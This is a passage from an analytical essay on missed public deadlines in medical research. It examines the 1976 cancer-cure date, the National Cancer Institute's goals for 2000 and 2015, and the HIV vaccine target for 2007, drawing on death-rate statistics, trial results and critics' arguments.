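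Hardly anyone criticized the date. Rettig found that nobody in Congress, the NCI, the American Cancer Society or the panel called the 1976 resolution preposterous, and that the scientific community was silent too. Vincent DeVita, who directed the NCI in the 1980s, wrote in 1991 that the hope of success by 1976 was too optimistic "and everyone knew that". If so, the experts did little to tell the public. The resolution didn't commit them to anything, and openly contradicting it might have lost them supporters in Congress just as their budget was about to grow.

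### Viruses and breast screening

The closest thing to a single theory of cancer was that viruses caused it. If that were true of most human cancers, scientists could perhaps find the viruses and make vaccines, as they had done for polio. Nixon mentioned in May 1971 that researchers had used more than 110 viruses to produce cancer in animals. In the mid-1960s the NCI had started a programme to look for human cancer viruses, and it expanded the work with the new money. It did much of this through contracts, in which the institute's staff choose the research and pay a laboratory to do it, rather than through grants, in which researchers propose their own projects and other scientists judge them.

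In 1974 a committee led by Norton Zinder, a molecular biologist at Rockefeller University, reviewed the programme for the National Cancer Advisory Board. It concluded that scientists had known too little to justify such a narrowly directed effort. It also found that a small group had too much control over the contracts, and that some of the people helping to run the programme also received money from it. The committee wanted the NCI to open the programme to more outside scientists and have them review the contracts.

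This is a clear example of applied research that went ahead before the basic science could support it, as critics of the Act had feared. The 1976 date can't have caused the programme, which began several years before anyone proposed the date. It may have made the programme harder to slow down, because looking for a virus was a more obvious route to an early cure than studying how normal cells grow. But Lasker's campaign and the animal results would have favoured the programme anyway.

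Haste did more direct harm in breast cancer screening. In 1972 the NCI and the American Cancer Society began a national demonstration project that enrolled more than 270,000 women aged 35 to 74. Doctors examined them by hand and with mammography (breast X-rays) or thermography, which measures heat from the skin. Some evidence already supported screening. In a separate study of 31,000 women, deaths from breast cancer had fallen by a third over five years.

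In The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective*, Otis Brawley, an oncologist and epidemiologist at Johns Hopkins University, cites the project as an example of science put into practice too fast. Researchers had not fully assessed the value of mammography. Radiologists had too little training in reading the images, as did pathologists in reading the biopsies. A specialist later re-examined 506 very small growths the project had found and decided that 66, about 13%, were neither invasive cancer nor its earliest, non-invasive form. Nearly all of those 66 women had already been treated, usually with a radical mastectomy, which removes the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes in the armpit. An audit also found that machine quality and radiation dose varied widely.

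The pressure to show quick benefits to patients probably contributed to this. That pressure came at least as much from the Act, which gave the NCI money and instructions to bring research into practice, as from the bicentennial.

### The reckoning of 1975 and 1976

In January 1975, eighteen months before the bicentennial, the NCI's director, Frank Rauscher, published a progress report, "Cancer Program is well underway". He wrote of the "ultimate conquest" of cancer without mentioning 1976, and gave reducing illness and deaths as the nearer-term aim. Technically he had not redefined the goal, since the NCI had never adopted the campaign's date, but readers who remembered the advertisements might still have wondered what had happened to the 1976 deadline.

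Much of the report describes activity, including new centres, more than 100 cancer control grants and contracts, and a database of research. It also contains some important clinical results. In a trial of women whose breast cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, doctors gave some patients a drug after surgery and others a placebo. Among those who had not reached menopause, the cancer returned in 1 of 30 women on the drug and 11 of 37 on the placebo. Another trial found that, after two years, the rate of recurrence was about the same with less drastic surgery as with radical mastectomy. These results were early, but they raised hopes of better treatment for many patients.

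Brawley thinks that Rauscher relied too much on indirect signs of success. He points out that the report covers at length early detection and the share of patients alive after five years, neither of which shows that fewer people are dying. Suppose a tumour will kill a woman at 60 whatever her doctors do. If they find it when she is 57, she dies within five years of diagnosis. If screening finds it when she is 54, she counts as a five-year survivor, although she dies at the same age. Women treated for a cancer they never had also raise the survival figure. A fall in the age-adjusted death rate would have been better evidence, but the rate had not fallen.

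Brawley adds that reports like Rauscher's were a common way to maintain public support. Rauscher's did not quiet critics for long. In May 1975 CBS reported that the American Cancer Society was answering claims that the programme was "wasteful and ineffective". In August an NBC correspondent said there was "little tangible to show" for the money, in footage that Retro Report included. Some critics called the war on cancer "a medical Vietnam". Others wanted more spent on prevention and less on laboratory research. The cancer death rate was still rising at the bicentennial in 1976.

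The people most responsible for the date had little to lose by then. Yarborough had lost his seat in 1970. Nixon, who got much of the blame, had resigned over Watergate. Lasker held no office. The questions went to the NCI. Arthur Upton, its director from 1977 to 1979, often had to explain why cancer research hadn't moved as fast as Apollo or the wartime atomic bomb project. He replied, as Craig Thompson did decades later, that those had been engineering projects. His answer was sound, but officials had invited the comparison themselves when they asked for the money.

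### What the money produced, and what the date added

Jonathan Rhoads, the first chairman of the National Cancer Advisory Board, said in 1991 that the programme's leaders had put most of the new money into understanding how cancer starts and spreads, rather than into the endless hit-or-miss drug trials that many people had feared. Schmidt said much the same. Both men were defending a programme they had helped to run, but Lederberg, who had been more cautious from the start, also praised the breadth of the research.

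The unsuccessful hunt for human cancer viruses was still useful. Some animal viruses cause cancer because they carry an oncogene, a gene that drives cells to multiply. In 1976, Harold Varmus, Michael Bishop and their colleagues reported that the oncogene of a chicken virus closely resembled a gene in normal bird cells. The virus had evidently picked up the gene from an animal it infected. This suggested that cancer could begin with damage to a cell's own genes, without any virus, and gave researchers specific genes to study. Rauscher later called the identification of oncogenes perhaps one of the most important legacies of the NCI's virus work. David Korn, another chairman of the advisory board, said that the same investment in virology prepared the institute to respond to AIDS.

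After the Act passed, the NCI brought leading researchers to a retreat in Virginia, about a hundred at a time, and asked what they would do with unlimited resources. Rabson recalled that many of their ideas depended on technology that did not exist yet, such as methods for cloning and sequencing genes. More money could help develop those methods, but the researchers had no basis for promising them by 1976.

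Patients benefited, though less than the advertisements had suggested. By 1991 most children with cancer survived, compared with about 10% in 1970 by Nixon's figures, and doctors could cure most testicular cancers. But Rhoads noted that the great advances against leukemia and Hodgkin's disease came mostly just before the Act and had created much of the enthusiasm for it.

The law, its funding and earlier research deserve much more credit for these results than the 1976 deadline does. The deadline probably made the advertisements more memorable, and it gave Rooney an occasion for a resolution that Congress adopted without dissent. It may also have added some urgency to the panel's work. But the campaign had many other advantages, including widespread fear of cancer, Lasker's contacts and the children who had recovered from leukemia.

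The date was also almost certain to be missed. In the rule from the first section, p was close to zero, so the promise was worthwhile only if the mobilization the date produced, less any distortion, exceeded the full loss of credibility. That loss had not shown up in the NCI's appropriations by 1976, which had risen every year. It mainly hurt the reputation of the institute and its scientists.

Brawley partly defends the optimism. He wishes the campaigners had presented cancer research as a long-term investment, but he told Retro Report that if people had known it would take 40, 50 or 60 years, "they wouldn't have gone for it". He may be right about a wait that long, but Congress, at least, did not need a date as early as 1976. Nixon publicly warned in May 1971 that nobody knew how long the wait would be, and in November the House still voted for the programme by 350 to 5.

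## The National Cancer Institute's targets for 2000 and 2015

Private campaigners chose the 1976 date, which the National Cancer Institute (NCI) never adopted, but the institute set the next two itself. In the mid-1980s it announced a plan to halve the US cancer death rate by 2000, a target its staff had calculated from estimates of what prevention, screening and treatment could achieve. In 2003 its director, Andrew von Eschenbach, set a goal to "eliminate the suffering and death due to cancer" by 2015, but offered no such calculation. The country missed both targets by a wide margin.

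### How the NCI arrived at a halving

In July 1985 the National Cancer Advisory Board unanimously approved a staff report on the institute's goal for 2000. According to the excerpts in The Cancer Letter's *NCAB Approves Year 2000 Report*, the staff based the goal on "full, aggressive application of existing knowledge" and the treatment improvements they could reasonably expect over 15 years. They deliberately left out breakthroughs, so meeting the goal depended mostly on putting existing knowledge into practice.

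The staff set targets for behaviour and screening, including these:

| Measure | Starting point | Target for 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adults who smoke | 33.8% | 15% or less |
| 20-year-olds who smoke | 36% | Under 15% |
| Fat eaten per person per day | 160 grams | 100 grams |
| People who are obese | 20% | 5% |
| Women aged 40 to 70 who have a yearly mammogram | 15% | 80% |
| Women aged 40 to 70 who have a Pap smear (a test for early signs of cervical cancer) every three years | 57% | 85% |

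Vincent DeVita, the NCI's director, explained in 1986 how such changes would together halve the cancer death rate. Half of the reduction would come from prevention and screening and half from treatment. In *The Next Fifteen Years*, he estimated that halving the share of people who smoked by 1990 would cut the death rate by 15% by 2000. Fuller screening for breast and cervical cancer would cut it by 3%. Giving every patient the best existing treatment would cut it by another 10 to 15%, and advances already in sight by a further 10%.

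These figures add up to between 38% and 43%. DeVita gave no figure for diet, so diet had to supply the missing 7 to 12 points. Simple addition also flatters the total, because the same death can't be prevented twice. A man who avoids lung cancer by not smoking gains nothing from better lung cancer treatment. If each measure instead removes its percentage of the deaths that the others leave, the higher treatment estimate gives

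0.85 × 0.97 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.63

which is a cut of 37%. The lower estimate gives 33%. Changes in diet would then have to prevent between a fifth and a quarter of all the remaining cancer deaths.

The evidence that changing people's diets would reduce cancer deaths was weak. The staff cited an estimate that diet accounted for 35% of cancer deaths, but the plausible range was 10% to 70%, and trials of dietary changes were still under way. Richard Bloch, a board member, asked how well anyone had documented that eating less fat would reduce cancer deaths. Peter Greenwald, who ran the NCI's prevention division, answered that many studies of human populations suggested it.

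The treatment half of the goal depended on a single assumption, that survival would improve by 1.5% each year over the year before. At the time, about 49% of patients lived at least five years after diagnosis, after allowing for deaths from other causes. Fifteen years of 1.5% growth would raise that to about 61%. The share who died within five years would fall from 51% to 39%, a reduction of about a quarter, close to what DeVita expected from treatment.

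The assumed pace had some precedent, since survival had risen by roughly 1.5% a year from about 38% in the early 1960s. But most of that rise had come early, and survival was already 48% for patients diagnosed between 1973 and 1975.

### Half of the 1980 rate or half of a projected rate

NCI documents give two different baselines for the 2000 target. The 1985 staff report called for a 50% cut in the death rate *projected* for 2000. That projection assumed that cancer, especially lung cancer, would keep rising as it had over the previous 30 years. A year later DeVita wrote that the goal was to halve the rate "from the 1980 level".

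The staff had calculated the 50% from the projected rate, so that was the original baseline. The year 1980 appears in their report because they used that year's population as the standard for age adjustment, which may be how it came to be taken for the baseline. Still, DeVita was the institute's director and was writing for cancer doctors, so it is fair to hold the NCI to his version too.

The choice of baseline makes a modest difference. If the death rate had kept rising as it did from 1962 to 1982, it would have reached about 200 per 100,000 in 2000. Half of that is 100, compared with about 92 for half of the 1980 rate. On these rough figures, the staff's goal was a cut of about 46% from the 1980 level.

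Using DeVita's baseline, the formula from the first section gives the steady yearly fall needed:

1 − 0.5^(1/20) = 3.4%

By 1985 the rate had not started to fall. Halving it in the remaining fifteen years would have taken 4.5% a year.

### What happened to the death rate

Two outside researchers soon said that the NCI would not meet its 2000 goal. John Bailar, a Harvard biostatistician who had once worked at the NCI, and Elaine Smith of the University of Iowa published *Progress Against Cancer?* in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1986. They calculated that the age-adjusted death rate had risen by 8.7% between 1962 and 1982, from 170.2 to 185.1 per 100,000. They plotted the 2000 goal on a chart of past rates and said that reaching it would take a "precipitous and unprecedented decline".

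Eleven years later, Bailar and Heather Gornik of the University of Chicago reported in *Cancer Undefeated* (1997) that the rate had risen from 189.6 in 1970, the year before the National Cancer Act, to a peak of 203.0 in 1991. By 1994 it had fallen to 200.9, still 6% higher than in 1970.

Bailar had meanwhile switched from the 1980 standard population to the 1990 one, which raises the 1982 rate from 185.1 to about 195.6. The table uses the 1990 standard throughout and substitutes the 1982 rate for the 1980 rate. The last column shows what the rate would have been if it had fallen steadily to half that level by 2000.

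| Year | Actual rate | Rate on a steady path to the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1986 | 199.0 | 159 |
| 1988 | 199.8 | 148 |
| 1991 | 203.0 | 134 |
| 1994 | 200.9 | 120 |

Judging the NCI against a steady path to its target is somewhat unfair in the early years, because the benefits of quitting smoking take up to ten years to show in the death rate. Members of the advisory board had asked the staff to add a projection for each year from 1985 to 2000, which would have provided a better test.

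By 1994, though, the timing of the benefits hardly mattered, because the cancer death rate would have had to fall by 11% a year for six years to reach about 98 per 100,000 in 2000. Since 1991 it had fallen by about a third of 1% a year. In 2000 it was only a few per cent below its 1980 level.

The overall death rate combined opposite trends among younger and older people. From 1970 to 1994 the rate fell by about 25% among people under 55 and rose by 15 to 20% among older people, who make up most of those who die of cancer. Better treatment roughly halved the rate among children. But children under 15 accounted for only 1,699 of about 530,000 cancer deaths in 1993, so even a complete cure for childhood cancer would barely have lowered the national rate.

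### Why the 2000 goal failed

The NCI did not get the money it had said it would need, about $2 billion a year by 1990. The Cancer Letter had warned in 1985 that the date would slip to 2001 if Congress didn't provide a large increase at once. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'War on Cancer' Strategy Challenged by Critics*, the NCI's budget for 1990 was $1.56 billion, slightly less than the year before. It was the first cut since the 1971 Act. AIDS was competing for the same funds, and the NCI could pay for only 15 to 20% of the research projects it considered worthwhile, compared with 30 to 35% a decade earlier.

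A public deadline with a detailed plan and a price did not produce the requested budget. It may have prevented a deeper cut, but the record contains no evidence of that.

More money would probably not have been enough. The NCI could study how to help people stop smoking, but it could not tax cigarettes or change what Americans ate. David Korn, the chairman of the advisory board, had warned before the board approved the plan that "much of the effort will be out of our hands." The assumption about treatment also failed. Bailar told the Los Angeles Times that five-year survival had been 48.6% for patients diagnosed from 1973 to 1978 and 49% for those diagnosed from 1978 to 1984. At the assumed 1.5% a year, it would have risen by about four points over that interval.

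Korn had also feared that if progress lagged, the NCI would distort its spending, putting more and more into huge population studies as 2000 approached, and "wind up chasing our tails". The institute did commit to one such study, a trial of a low-fat diet to prevent breast cancer that could cost up to $100 million over ten years. It is debatable whether this was a distortion, since the goal depended on a claim about diet that only a trial could test.

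In late 1989 Greenwald still called the target reachable, but he casually redefined it as cutting cancer deaths "by one-half, or perhaps one-quarter". Bailar said there was "no hope whatever" of halving cancer deaths.

### Survival or deaths as the measure of progress

The argument over the 2000 goal was also about how to measure progress against cancer. The NCI had chosen the age-adjusted death rate for its target, but it usually described past progress by the share of patients alive five years after diagnosis. It also had a short-term goal of raising this share to 50%. Bailar and Smith objected that this share could rise without anyone living longer.

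Earlier diagnosis can raise the five-year survival rate, as it could have in the NCI's 1975 progress report. Counting harmless growths that look like cancer under a microscope can also raise it. Suppose doctors diagnose 1,000 people with dangerous cancers and 400 of them live five years, a survival rate of 40%. If a new test then finds harmless growths in 250 more people, all of whom live five years, the rate rises to 52% (650 of 1,250), even though the same 600 people have died.

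In trials of lung cancer screening, the screened groups had more cancers detected, at earlier stages, and much higher survival than the unscreened groups, but nearly as many deaths. Prostate cancer later provided an even larger example. New cases per 100,000 people doubled between 1974 and 1990 as testing spread, with no visible effect on the death rate.

The NCI's 50% goal referred to *relative* survival, which divides the share of patients alive after five years by the share expected to be alive among similar people in the general population. For white patients diagnosed in 1978, relative survival was 49.2%, but only 40.1% were alive after five years. The adjustment is reasonable because some patients die of other causes, but a listener who heard that half of patients survived would probably not have realized the figure was adjusted.

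The NCI's main reply was that death rates respond too slowly to new treatments. The Cancer Letter's *DCPC Board Approves New CCOP RFA* (1986) reports Greenwald's argument that 18% of the women who died of breast cancer in 1982 had been diagnosed before 1972, so their deaths could show little about treatments that came into use in the late 1970s. He called survival the earlier indicator, because better survival in clinical trials had always led to lower death rates later.

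DeVita was angrier, telling the advisory board that Bailar's article was "the most irresponsible article I have ever read" and accusing him of timing it to hurt the NCI's budget, according to The Cancer Letter's *Bailar NEJM Article "Irresponsible, Purposely Misleading," Ignored Facts, DeVita Tells NCAB* (1986). He added that 28% of the budget already went to prevention research. In a letter to the journal, he and Korn objected to judging such a broad programme by one number.

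Bailar and Smith answered that most people who die of cancer do so within two or three years of diagnosis. The main exception, breast cancer, caused only 9% of cancer deaths. Large improvements in treatment by 1981 should therefore have shown up in the death rate for 1983, but did not.

Other critics pointed to younger patients. Deborah del Junco and John Annegers, of the University of Texas, thought a single age-adjusted figure concealed real progress. They showed that between 1950 and 1980 the cancer death rate had fallen by 31% among people aged 30 to 34, while rising by 21% among those aged 65 to 69. Bailar and Smith replied that the fall meant about 8 fewer deaths per 100,000 people and the rise about 125 more. A doctor at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, suggested counting the years of life lost to cancer before 65, which had fallen by 4% between 1979 and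 1984. Bailar and Smith objected that this measure gave no value to life after 65.

Bailar and Smith had the stronger argument about the 2000 goal. Greenwald was right that survival is useful within a trial, where doctors diagnose all the patients in the same way before assigning them to treatments, so a difference between the groups means that one treatment kept people alive longer. But survival can differ between patients in 1975 and patients in 1985 because methods of diagnosis changed in between. The NCI's goal relied on this second kind of comparison, since its staff assumed that a steady rise in national survival would produce a matching fall in deaths.

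The delay Greenwald described also made his own deadline harder to meet. If a new treatment takes a decade to affect the national death rate, most treatments introduced in the 1990s would come too late to affect the rate in 2000.

Bailar was less convincing about what to do instead. He wanted the NCI to move money from treatment to prevention, and in 1997 he suggested giving prevention two-thirds of the budget. When the editor of The Cancer Letter asked how he had arrived at that share, he called it a "rubber number" based on his sense of the field (*Critic Bailar Declares The Defeat Of Cancer Treatment*, 1997). Samuel Broder, who had succeeded DeVita as director, thought it "insane" to credit early detection and not treatment for the recent fall in deaths, since finding a tumour early saves nobody unless a doctor then treats it.

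By then the two sides agreed on the basic facts. The NCI reported a 2.6% fall in the death rate from 1991 to 1995, and Bailar and Gornik a 1.0% fall from 1991 to 1994. The NCI had one more year of data and adjusted to the 1970 population, which was younger than that of 1990 and so gave more weight to the age groups in which death rates were falling fastest. Both sides expected the decline to continue. Bailar and Gornik thought it would do so mainly because Americans had been smoking less.

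### Von Eschenbach's goal for 2015

The 2000 goal seems to have made later directors careful. In a May 2003 interview, The Cancer Letter's editors reminded von Eschenbach that his two immediate predecessors had refused to make predictions, and that earlier directors who made them had fared badly. This is about the clearest sign of lost credibility. Any financial cost is hard to find, because by 2003 the NCI had the largest budget in its history.

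Von Eschenbach, a cancer surgeon and cancer survivor, had unexpectedly announced the 2015 goal that February in the middle of a talk to the advisory board. The members were silent, and he later told them they had looked "stunned".

Von Eschenbach defended the date in The Cancer Letter's *Von Eschenbach Presents His "2015 Goal" As Logical Progression Of Cancer Program* (2003). Cancer develops in stages, from a first susceptible cell to a tumour that spreads and kills, and he thought doctors could interrupt it at many points. They could prevent some cancers, remove others early, and turn still others into chronic diseases that people lived with, as they do with diabetes. He said this did not require a complete understanding of cancer: "We need to just know enough." He did not claim that cancer itself would disappear, and said he had no idea when it would.

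He argued that 2015 was realistic because knowledge of cancer was growing exponentially, along with the money, scientists and technology available to study it. People who extrapolated in a straight line would therefore underestimate what twelve years could bring. He called the goal "a natural extrapolation of the progress that has been made".

The weak point in this argument is the step from more knowledge to fewer deaths. If knowledge doubles every three years and each doubling prevents the same number of deaths, knowledge grows exponentially but deaths fall only linearly. To meet the goal, each of the four doublings between 2003 and 2015 would have to cut annual cancer deaths by a quarter of the 2003 total. If each doubling prevented fewer deaths than the last, because the easiest problems had been solved first, the goal would be even harder to reach.

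Little in the record suggested that new knowledge would lower the death rate quickly. Scientists learned a great deal about cancer between 1971 and 1991, yet the death rate rose throughout. Von Eschenbach could reply that new knowledge takes time to reach patients, but a long delay would make a twelve-year deadline harder to meet.

The arithmetic of the goal was also far more demanding than in 1985. No constant yearly percentage ever reduces a rate to zero. Even if "eliminate" meant only a 90% cut, the yearly fall from 2003 would have to be

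1 − 0.1^(1/12) = 17.5%

which is about five times the 3.4% that the country had failed to achieve for the 2000 goal.

The interviewers, Kirsten Boyd Goldberg and Paul Goldberg, kept asking which treatments would do this. They pointed out that Iressa, the newest cancer drug, seemed to help very few lung cancer patients. Von Eschenbach answered that no single drug would be a magic bullet. He mentioned trials of a drug, a vitamin and a mineral to prevent prostate cancer, a scan that might find lung cancer early, and blood tests based on patterns of proteins. He said researchers had already proved that drugs could in principle prevent cancer, and "what I have to do is get more of them".

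This was a list of possibilities, with no estimate of how likely each one was. Backing several approaches at once improves the odds, as it did with the Covid-19 vaccines. But one successful vaccine could protect people against Covid-19, while eliminating deaths from cancer would require a success against every common type.

### The advisory board's questions

In June 2003 von Eschenbach went back to the advisory board, and this time the members asked questions. The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Defends Goal To Eliminate Suffering, Death From Cancer By 2015* (2003) describes the meeting. Ralph Freedman, a cancer specialist from Texas, supported a time limit but wanted "some realism", partly to keep the confidence of patients and the people who care for them. He also noted how much depended on whether people stopped smoking. Susan Love, a breast surgeon, called the goal valid but asked how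 anyone would measure it, and whether the NCI would announce in 2015 that nobody had died of cancer that year.

Von Eschenbach acknowledged that the institute had not yet developed measures of progress. He warned that these measures would not improve in a straight line, because the solution to cancer might arrive exponentially, just as cancer grows. If so, slow progress in 2008 or 2010 would not have been evidence that the goal was in trouble, and a critic could not have shown that the plan was failing until it was too late to change it.

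There would also be no written plan. He said he did not believe in plans that people "put on a shelf", and preferred continuing planning, with the NCI's leaders meeting for a day every three months. He called this "ready, fire, steer". The approach had some merit, because nobody could have written a reliable twelve-year schedule for cancer research, but it also required a way to tell whether the work was on course.

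### What the 2015 goal changed at the NCI

The NCI listed eight priority areas for 2015. Von Eschenbach described several to the board, including early detection and prevention, a more integrated system of clinical trials, shared computer systems for research data, and reducing differences in care between groups of patients. He also began recruiting a deputy director to bring new treatments into use.

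The most concrete step was a joint task force with the FDA to speed up the development and approval of cancer drugs. One of its subjects was surrogate endpoints. These are early signs that a drug is working, such as a shrinking tumour or a change in a protein, and they are used in place of evidence that patients live longer. Von Eschenbach expected future trials to rely more on these signs and less on survival.

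Judging drugs by early signs, such as a change in a protein, would let companies finish trials sooner, which is attractive under a twelve-year deadline. But these signs would be even less direct evidence about deaths than the five-year survival figures Bailar had criticized. A drug can change a protein without helping the patient, so researchers first have to show that the early sign reliably predicts a longer life. Von Eschenbach accepted that this needed a lot of work.

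Much of this activity is hard to credit to the deadline, because NCI and FDA scientists were already working together on protein tests and outside groups were already studying how to speed up drug development. When the interviewers remarked that scientists had been working on such things for some time, and that this was the NCI's job, von Eschenbach agreed, "It is not new." He argued that the goal would help people coordinate their work and commit to it, but nobody could check this without knowing what they would have done otherwise.

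When asked whether 2015 was a goal or a promise, von Eschenbach said that eliminating suffering and death from cancer was an attainable goal. He promised to be "steadfast" in pursuing it as director. He left the NCI in 2006, nine years before the deadline, to run the FDA. Cancer killed nearly 600,000 Americans in 2015.

### A target with a model and one without

The calculation behind the 2000 goal did not make it realistic, because the goal depended on large changes in smoking, diet and treatment all happening at once. If each change had independently had an even chance of happening, the chance of all three would have been one in eight. The staff had also estimated what *could* happen if the country applied everything it knew, and this estimate became the target for 2000.

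The model made the goal easier to challenge. Bloch could question the evidence on fat, and 14 years before the deadline Bailar could compare the death rate with the target. By 1989 it was clear that survival was flat and the budget was well short of the plan. The NCI could have used this information to announce and explain a smaller target or a later date, but its officials mostly defended the original target.

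The 2015 goal was much harder to criticize in detail than the 2000 goal. Many critics called it implausible, but they couldn't show which assumption had failed, because von Eschenbach had not said how many deaths each approach should prevent or by when. This protected him from criticism along the way, but it also meant that the NCI could learn little from missing the date.

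## An HIV vaccine by 2007 and the end of breast cancer by 2020

Von Eschenbach offered no way to measure progress toward his 2015 goal. Two American advocacy groups, by contrast, published regular reports on progress toward other public deadlines. The AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition (AVAC) tracked President Clinton's 1997 goal of an HIV vaccine within ten years, and the National Breast Cancer Coalition tracked its own goal of ending breast cancer by 2020. Scientists reached neither goal. AVAC was already predicting failure after one year. The breast cancer coalition reworded its goal along the way and in 2020 declared itself "remarkably close".

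### Clinton's ten-year goal

In his *Commencement Address at Morgan State University in Baltimore, Maryland* (1997), Clinton recalled Kennedy's Moon pledge and asked the country to commit itself to "developing an AIDS vaccine within the next decade". He warned that there were "no guarantees", but said the question was no longer whether scientists could develop a vaccine, only when. He wanted a "truly effective" vaccine but didn't say how effective it had to be, or whether meeting the 2007 deadline required a vaccine already in use or only a successful trial.

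Advocates had asked for a goal before Clinton adopted one, and AVAC (2001) claims to have been the first organization to demand it, in 1996. Other activists were less pleased, because Clinton promised no new money. He pointed to a one-third rise in vaccine funding over two years that was already in the budget. He also announced a vaccine research centre at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), but the trade newsletter Pink Sheet reported that it would combine parts of two existing institutes and have no separate funds (*AIDS Vaccine Research Center To Be Formed at NIH, Clinton Announces*). In Gay Today, Ann Northrop of the protest group ACT UP said Clinton had "shuffled a couple dozen employees in his phony war on AIDS".

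Scientists were divided over the 2007 deadline, and nobody knew which immune response a vaccine had to produce. Carole Heilman, a senior NIH official, saw no reason to think the deadline could not be met, according to Scientific American's *AIDS Moonshot?*, but some researchers feared that missing it would demoralize the field. *Stalled vaccine effort gets new boost in U.S* (1997) reported that the head of the US vaccine effort called the timetable optimistic.

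Funding for HIV vaccine research rose after Clinton set the goal. NIH's spending on HIV vaccines grew from about $150 million in 1998 to $194 million in 1999. Worldwide spending grew from $186 million in 1997 to $759 million in 2005, or about 19% a year, according to Scientific American's *Ten Years Later, AIDS Vaccine Search Continues*. Clinton's goal probably contributed to the increase, but NIH's whole budget doubled between 1998 and 2003, and the International AIDS Vaccine Initiative (IAVI), which organized much of the work abroad, was founded a year before his speech. For 2000, Clinton requested an increase of only 5% for NIH's vaccine research.

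### The Vaccine Research Center

The new centre started slowly. When it had gone 18 months without a director, Clinton's AIDS advisory council expressed concern, according to a briefing paper from his Domestic Policy Council. AVAC blamed the job, because the director would answer to three people and have little control over money or staff. In April 1999, nearly two years after the speech, NIH appointed Gary Nabel, a gene therapy researcher. *Status of AIDS Vaccine Research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH)* (1999), by NIH's infectious disease institute, NIAID, describes a $30 million building where about 100 people would be able to take a vaccine from first idea to small batches for testing.

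The centre has not produced a working HIV vaccine, but it has contributed to vaccines against other viruses. Its scientists studied the shape of HIV's surface protein to learn how antibodies might block it, then used similar methods on RSV, a virus that causes severe lung infections in babies and older people. In 2013 they showed how to hold RSV's surface protein in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell. The first RSV vaccines, approved in 2023, use a protein in that shape. The centre also helped Moderna design its Covid-19 vaccine.

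These are large benefits, and they came from a centre that Clinton created to pursue his goal. It's less clear that the 2007 deadline helped produce them, since he could have founded the same centre without one.

### AVAC's countdown

A year after the speech, AVAC's *Will we have an HIV vaccine by 2007?* (1998) concluded that, at the current level of effort, there would be no vaccine by that date. A vaccine has to pass through animal studies, small safety trials (phase 1), larger trials of dose and immune response (phase 2) and finally trials with thousands of people (phase 3). AVAC therefore reasoned that any vaccine ready by 2007 would probably already be in phase 1 or close to it. Only a handful of candidates were that far along, and researchers had only ever started three phase 2 trials of HIV vaccines. Of 23 companies AVAC had interviewed, 6 still had a significant HIV vaccine programme.

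AVAC proposed interim goals so that people could judge progress before 2007. Each year, it wanted to see more research projects aimed at vaccines, more ideas tested in monkeys, more vaccines in phase 1, more companies involved and more products ready for larger trials. These goals had no numbers and mostly measured effort. But people could use them to spot a problem early, because a vaccine that had not entered phase 1 by about 2000 had little chance of being ready in 2007.

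AVAC's *8 Years and Counting* (1999) reported that the number of vaccines in early trials was falling and that only one product had reached a large trial. The same month, NIAID published a progress report to mark the second anniversary of the speech. It listed new leaders, 97 innovation grants and 52 vaccine trials since 1987, 50 of them phase 1. Both accounts were accurate, but a reader who saw only NIAID's could easily have thought that the vaccine was on schedule. AVAC had less reason to be tactful because it took no money from government or industry and had not itself promised a vaccine.

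AVAC's reports probably made the vacancies at NIH more embarrassing. According to California Healthline's *AIDS VACCINE*, newspapers reported AVAC's complaint that there were "no interim goals, no project director, no major new infusions of money". NIH filled several senior posts over the following year, but it was already looking for a director for the new centre, and AVAC still complained in 1999 that everything took too long.

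### The trials

HIV is unusually hard to vaccinate against. It attacks the helper T cells that direct the immune response, and it mutates so quickly that the viruses in one person can be as varied as all the influenza viruses in the world. People almost never clear the infection on their own, so researchers lacked the encouraging evidence they later had for Covid-19. These were the main trials of whether a vaccine prevented infection:

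| Trial | Vaccine | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VaxGen, mainly North America | A protein from HIV's surface, gp120 | 2003: no protection |
| Step, the Americas and Australia | A weakened cold virus carrying HIV genes | 2007: stopped early, no protection |
| RV144, Thailand | A canarypox virus carrying HIV genes, plus gp120 | 2009: 31% fewer infections |
| HVTN 505, United States | The Vaccine Research Center's DNA and cold virus vaccines | 2013: stopped early, no protection |
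| HVTN 702, South Africa | The Thai combination, adapted to the local type of HIV | 2020: stopped early, no protection |
| Imbokodo, southern Africa | A cold virus carrying genes chosen to cover many strains, plus a surface protein | 2021: no clear protection |
| Mosaico, the Americas and Europe | A similar combination | 2023: stopped early, no protection |

The Step trial was especially discouraging because some groups of vaccinated men had more infections than those who got a placebo. The Thai trial enrolled about 16,000 people, and 51 of those who got the vaccine became infected, compared with 74 who got the placebo. The difference was small enough that it might have been due to chance, and the South African trial did not reproduce it.

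Backing several vaccine candidates helped less with HIV than with Covid-19, because nearly all of the HIV candidates relied on antibodies against the surface protein, on T cells that kill infected cells, or on both. The immune system tends to concentrate on the most conspicuous parts of HIV, which vary from strain to strain. *Scientists are developing on-target HIV vaccines to avoid unhelpful immune responses* (aidsmap, 2026) describes newer vaccines meant to direct it elsewhere.

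The deadline also risked distorting research priorities. AVAC wanted more vaccines tested in people and complained that too much money was going to general studies of the immune response. Basic researchers wanted evidence of a suitable immune response before any large trial, as Watanabe reported in *An AIDS Vaccine by 2007?*. A ten-year deadline favoured AVAC's side, because only existing candidates could meet it. The results suggest that the basic researchers were closer to right, although AVAC had argued sensibly that even a failed trial can teach something. NIH largely resisted pressure from the deadline. It had declined to run large trials of gp120 vaccines in 1994, and VaxGen paid for most of its own.

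### After 2007

When the deadline came, AVAC acknowledged that "we have fallen short of the goal" (*AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition calls for renewed commitment to vaccine research*, 2007). In its annual report, *Resetting the Clock* (2007), AVAC joked that a vaccine had been "5 to 10 years" away for 5 to 10 years, and warned that the field would lose credibility if it was anything less than honest about how long the remaining work would take. It called for new deadlines for developing better candidates and expanded its own work to cover other ways of preventing HIV, such as male circumcision.

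The Step trial failed four months later, forcing a further rethink. AVAC (2008) urged organizations to revise what they told the public and to include "realistic expectations". IAVI's *AIDS Vaccine Blueprint* (2008) proposed dividing the mission into parts that were "more readily attainable" than a finished vaccine. This redefined the mission, but after the deadline had passed, and nobody claimed the old goal had been met. Worldwide spending on HIV vaccine research fell by about a tenth in 2008. The Step result and the financial crisis explain the drop at least as well as the missed deadline does.

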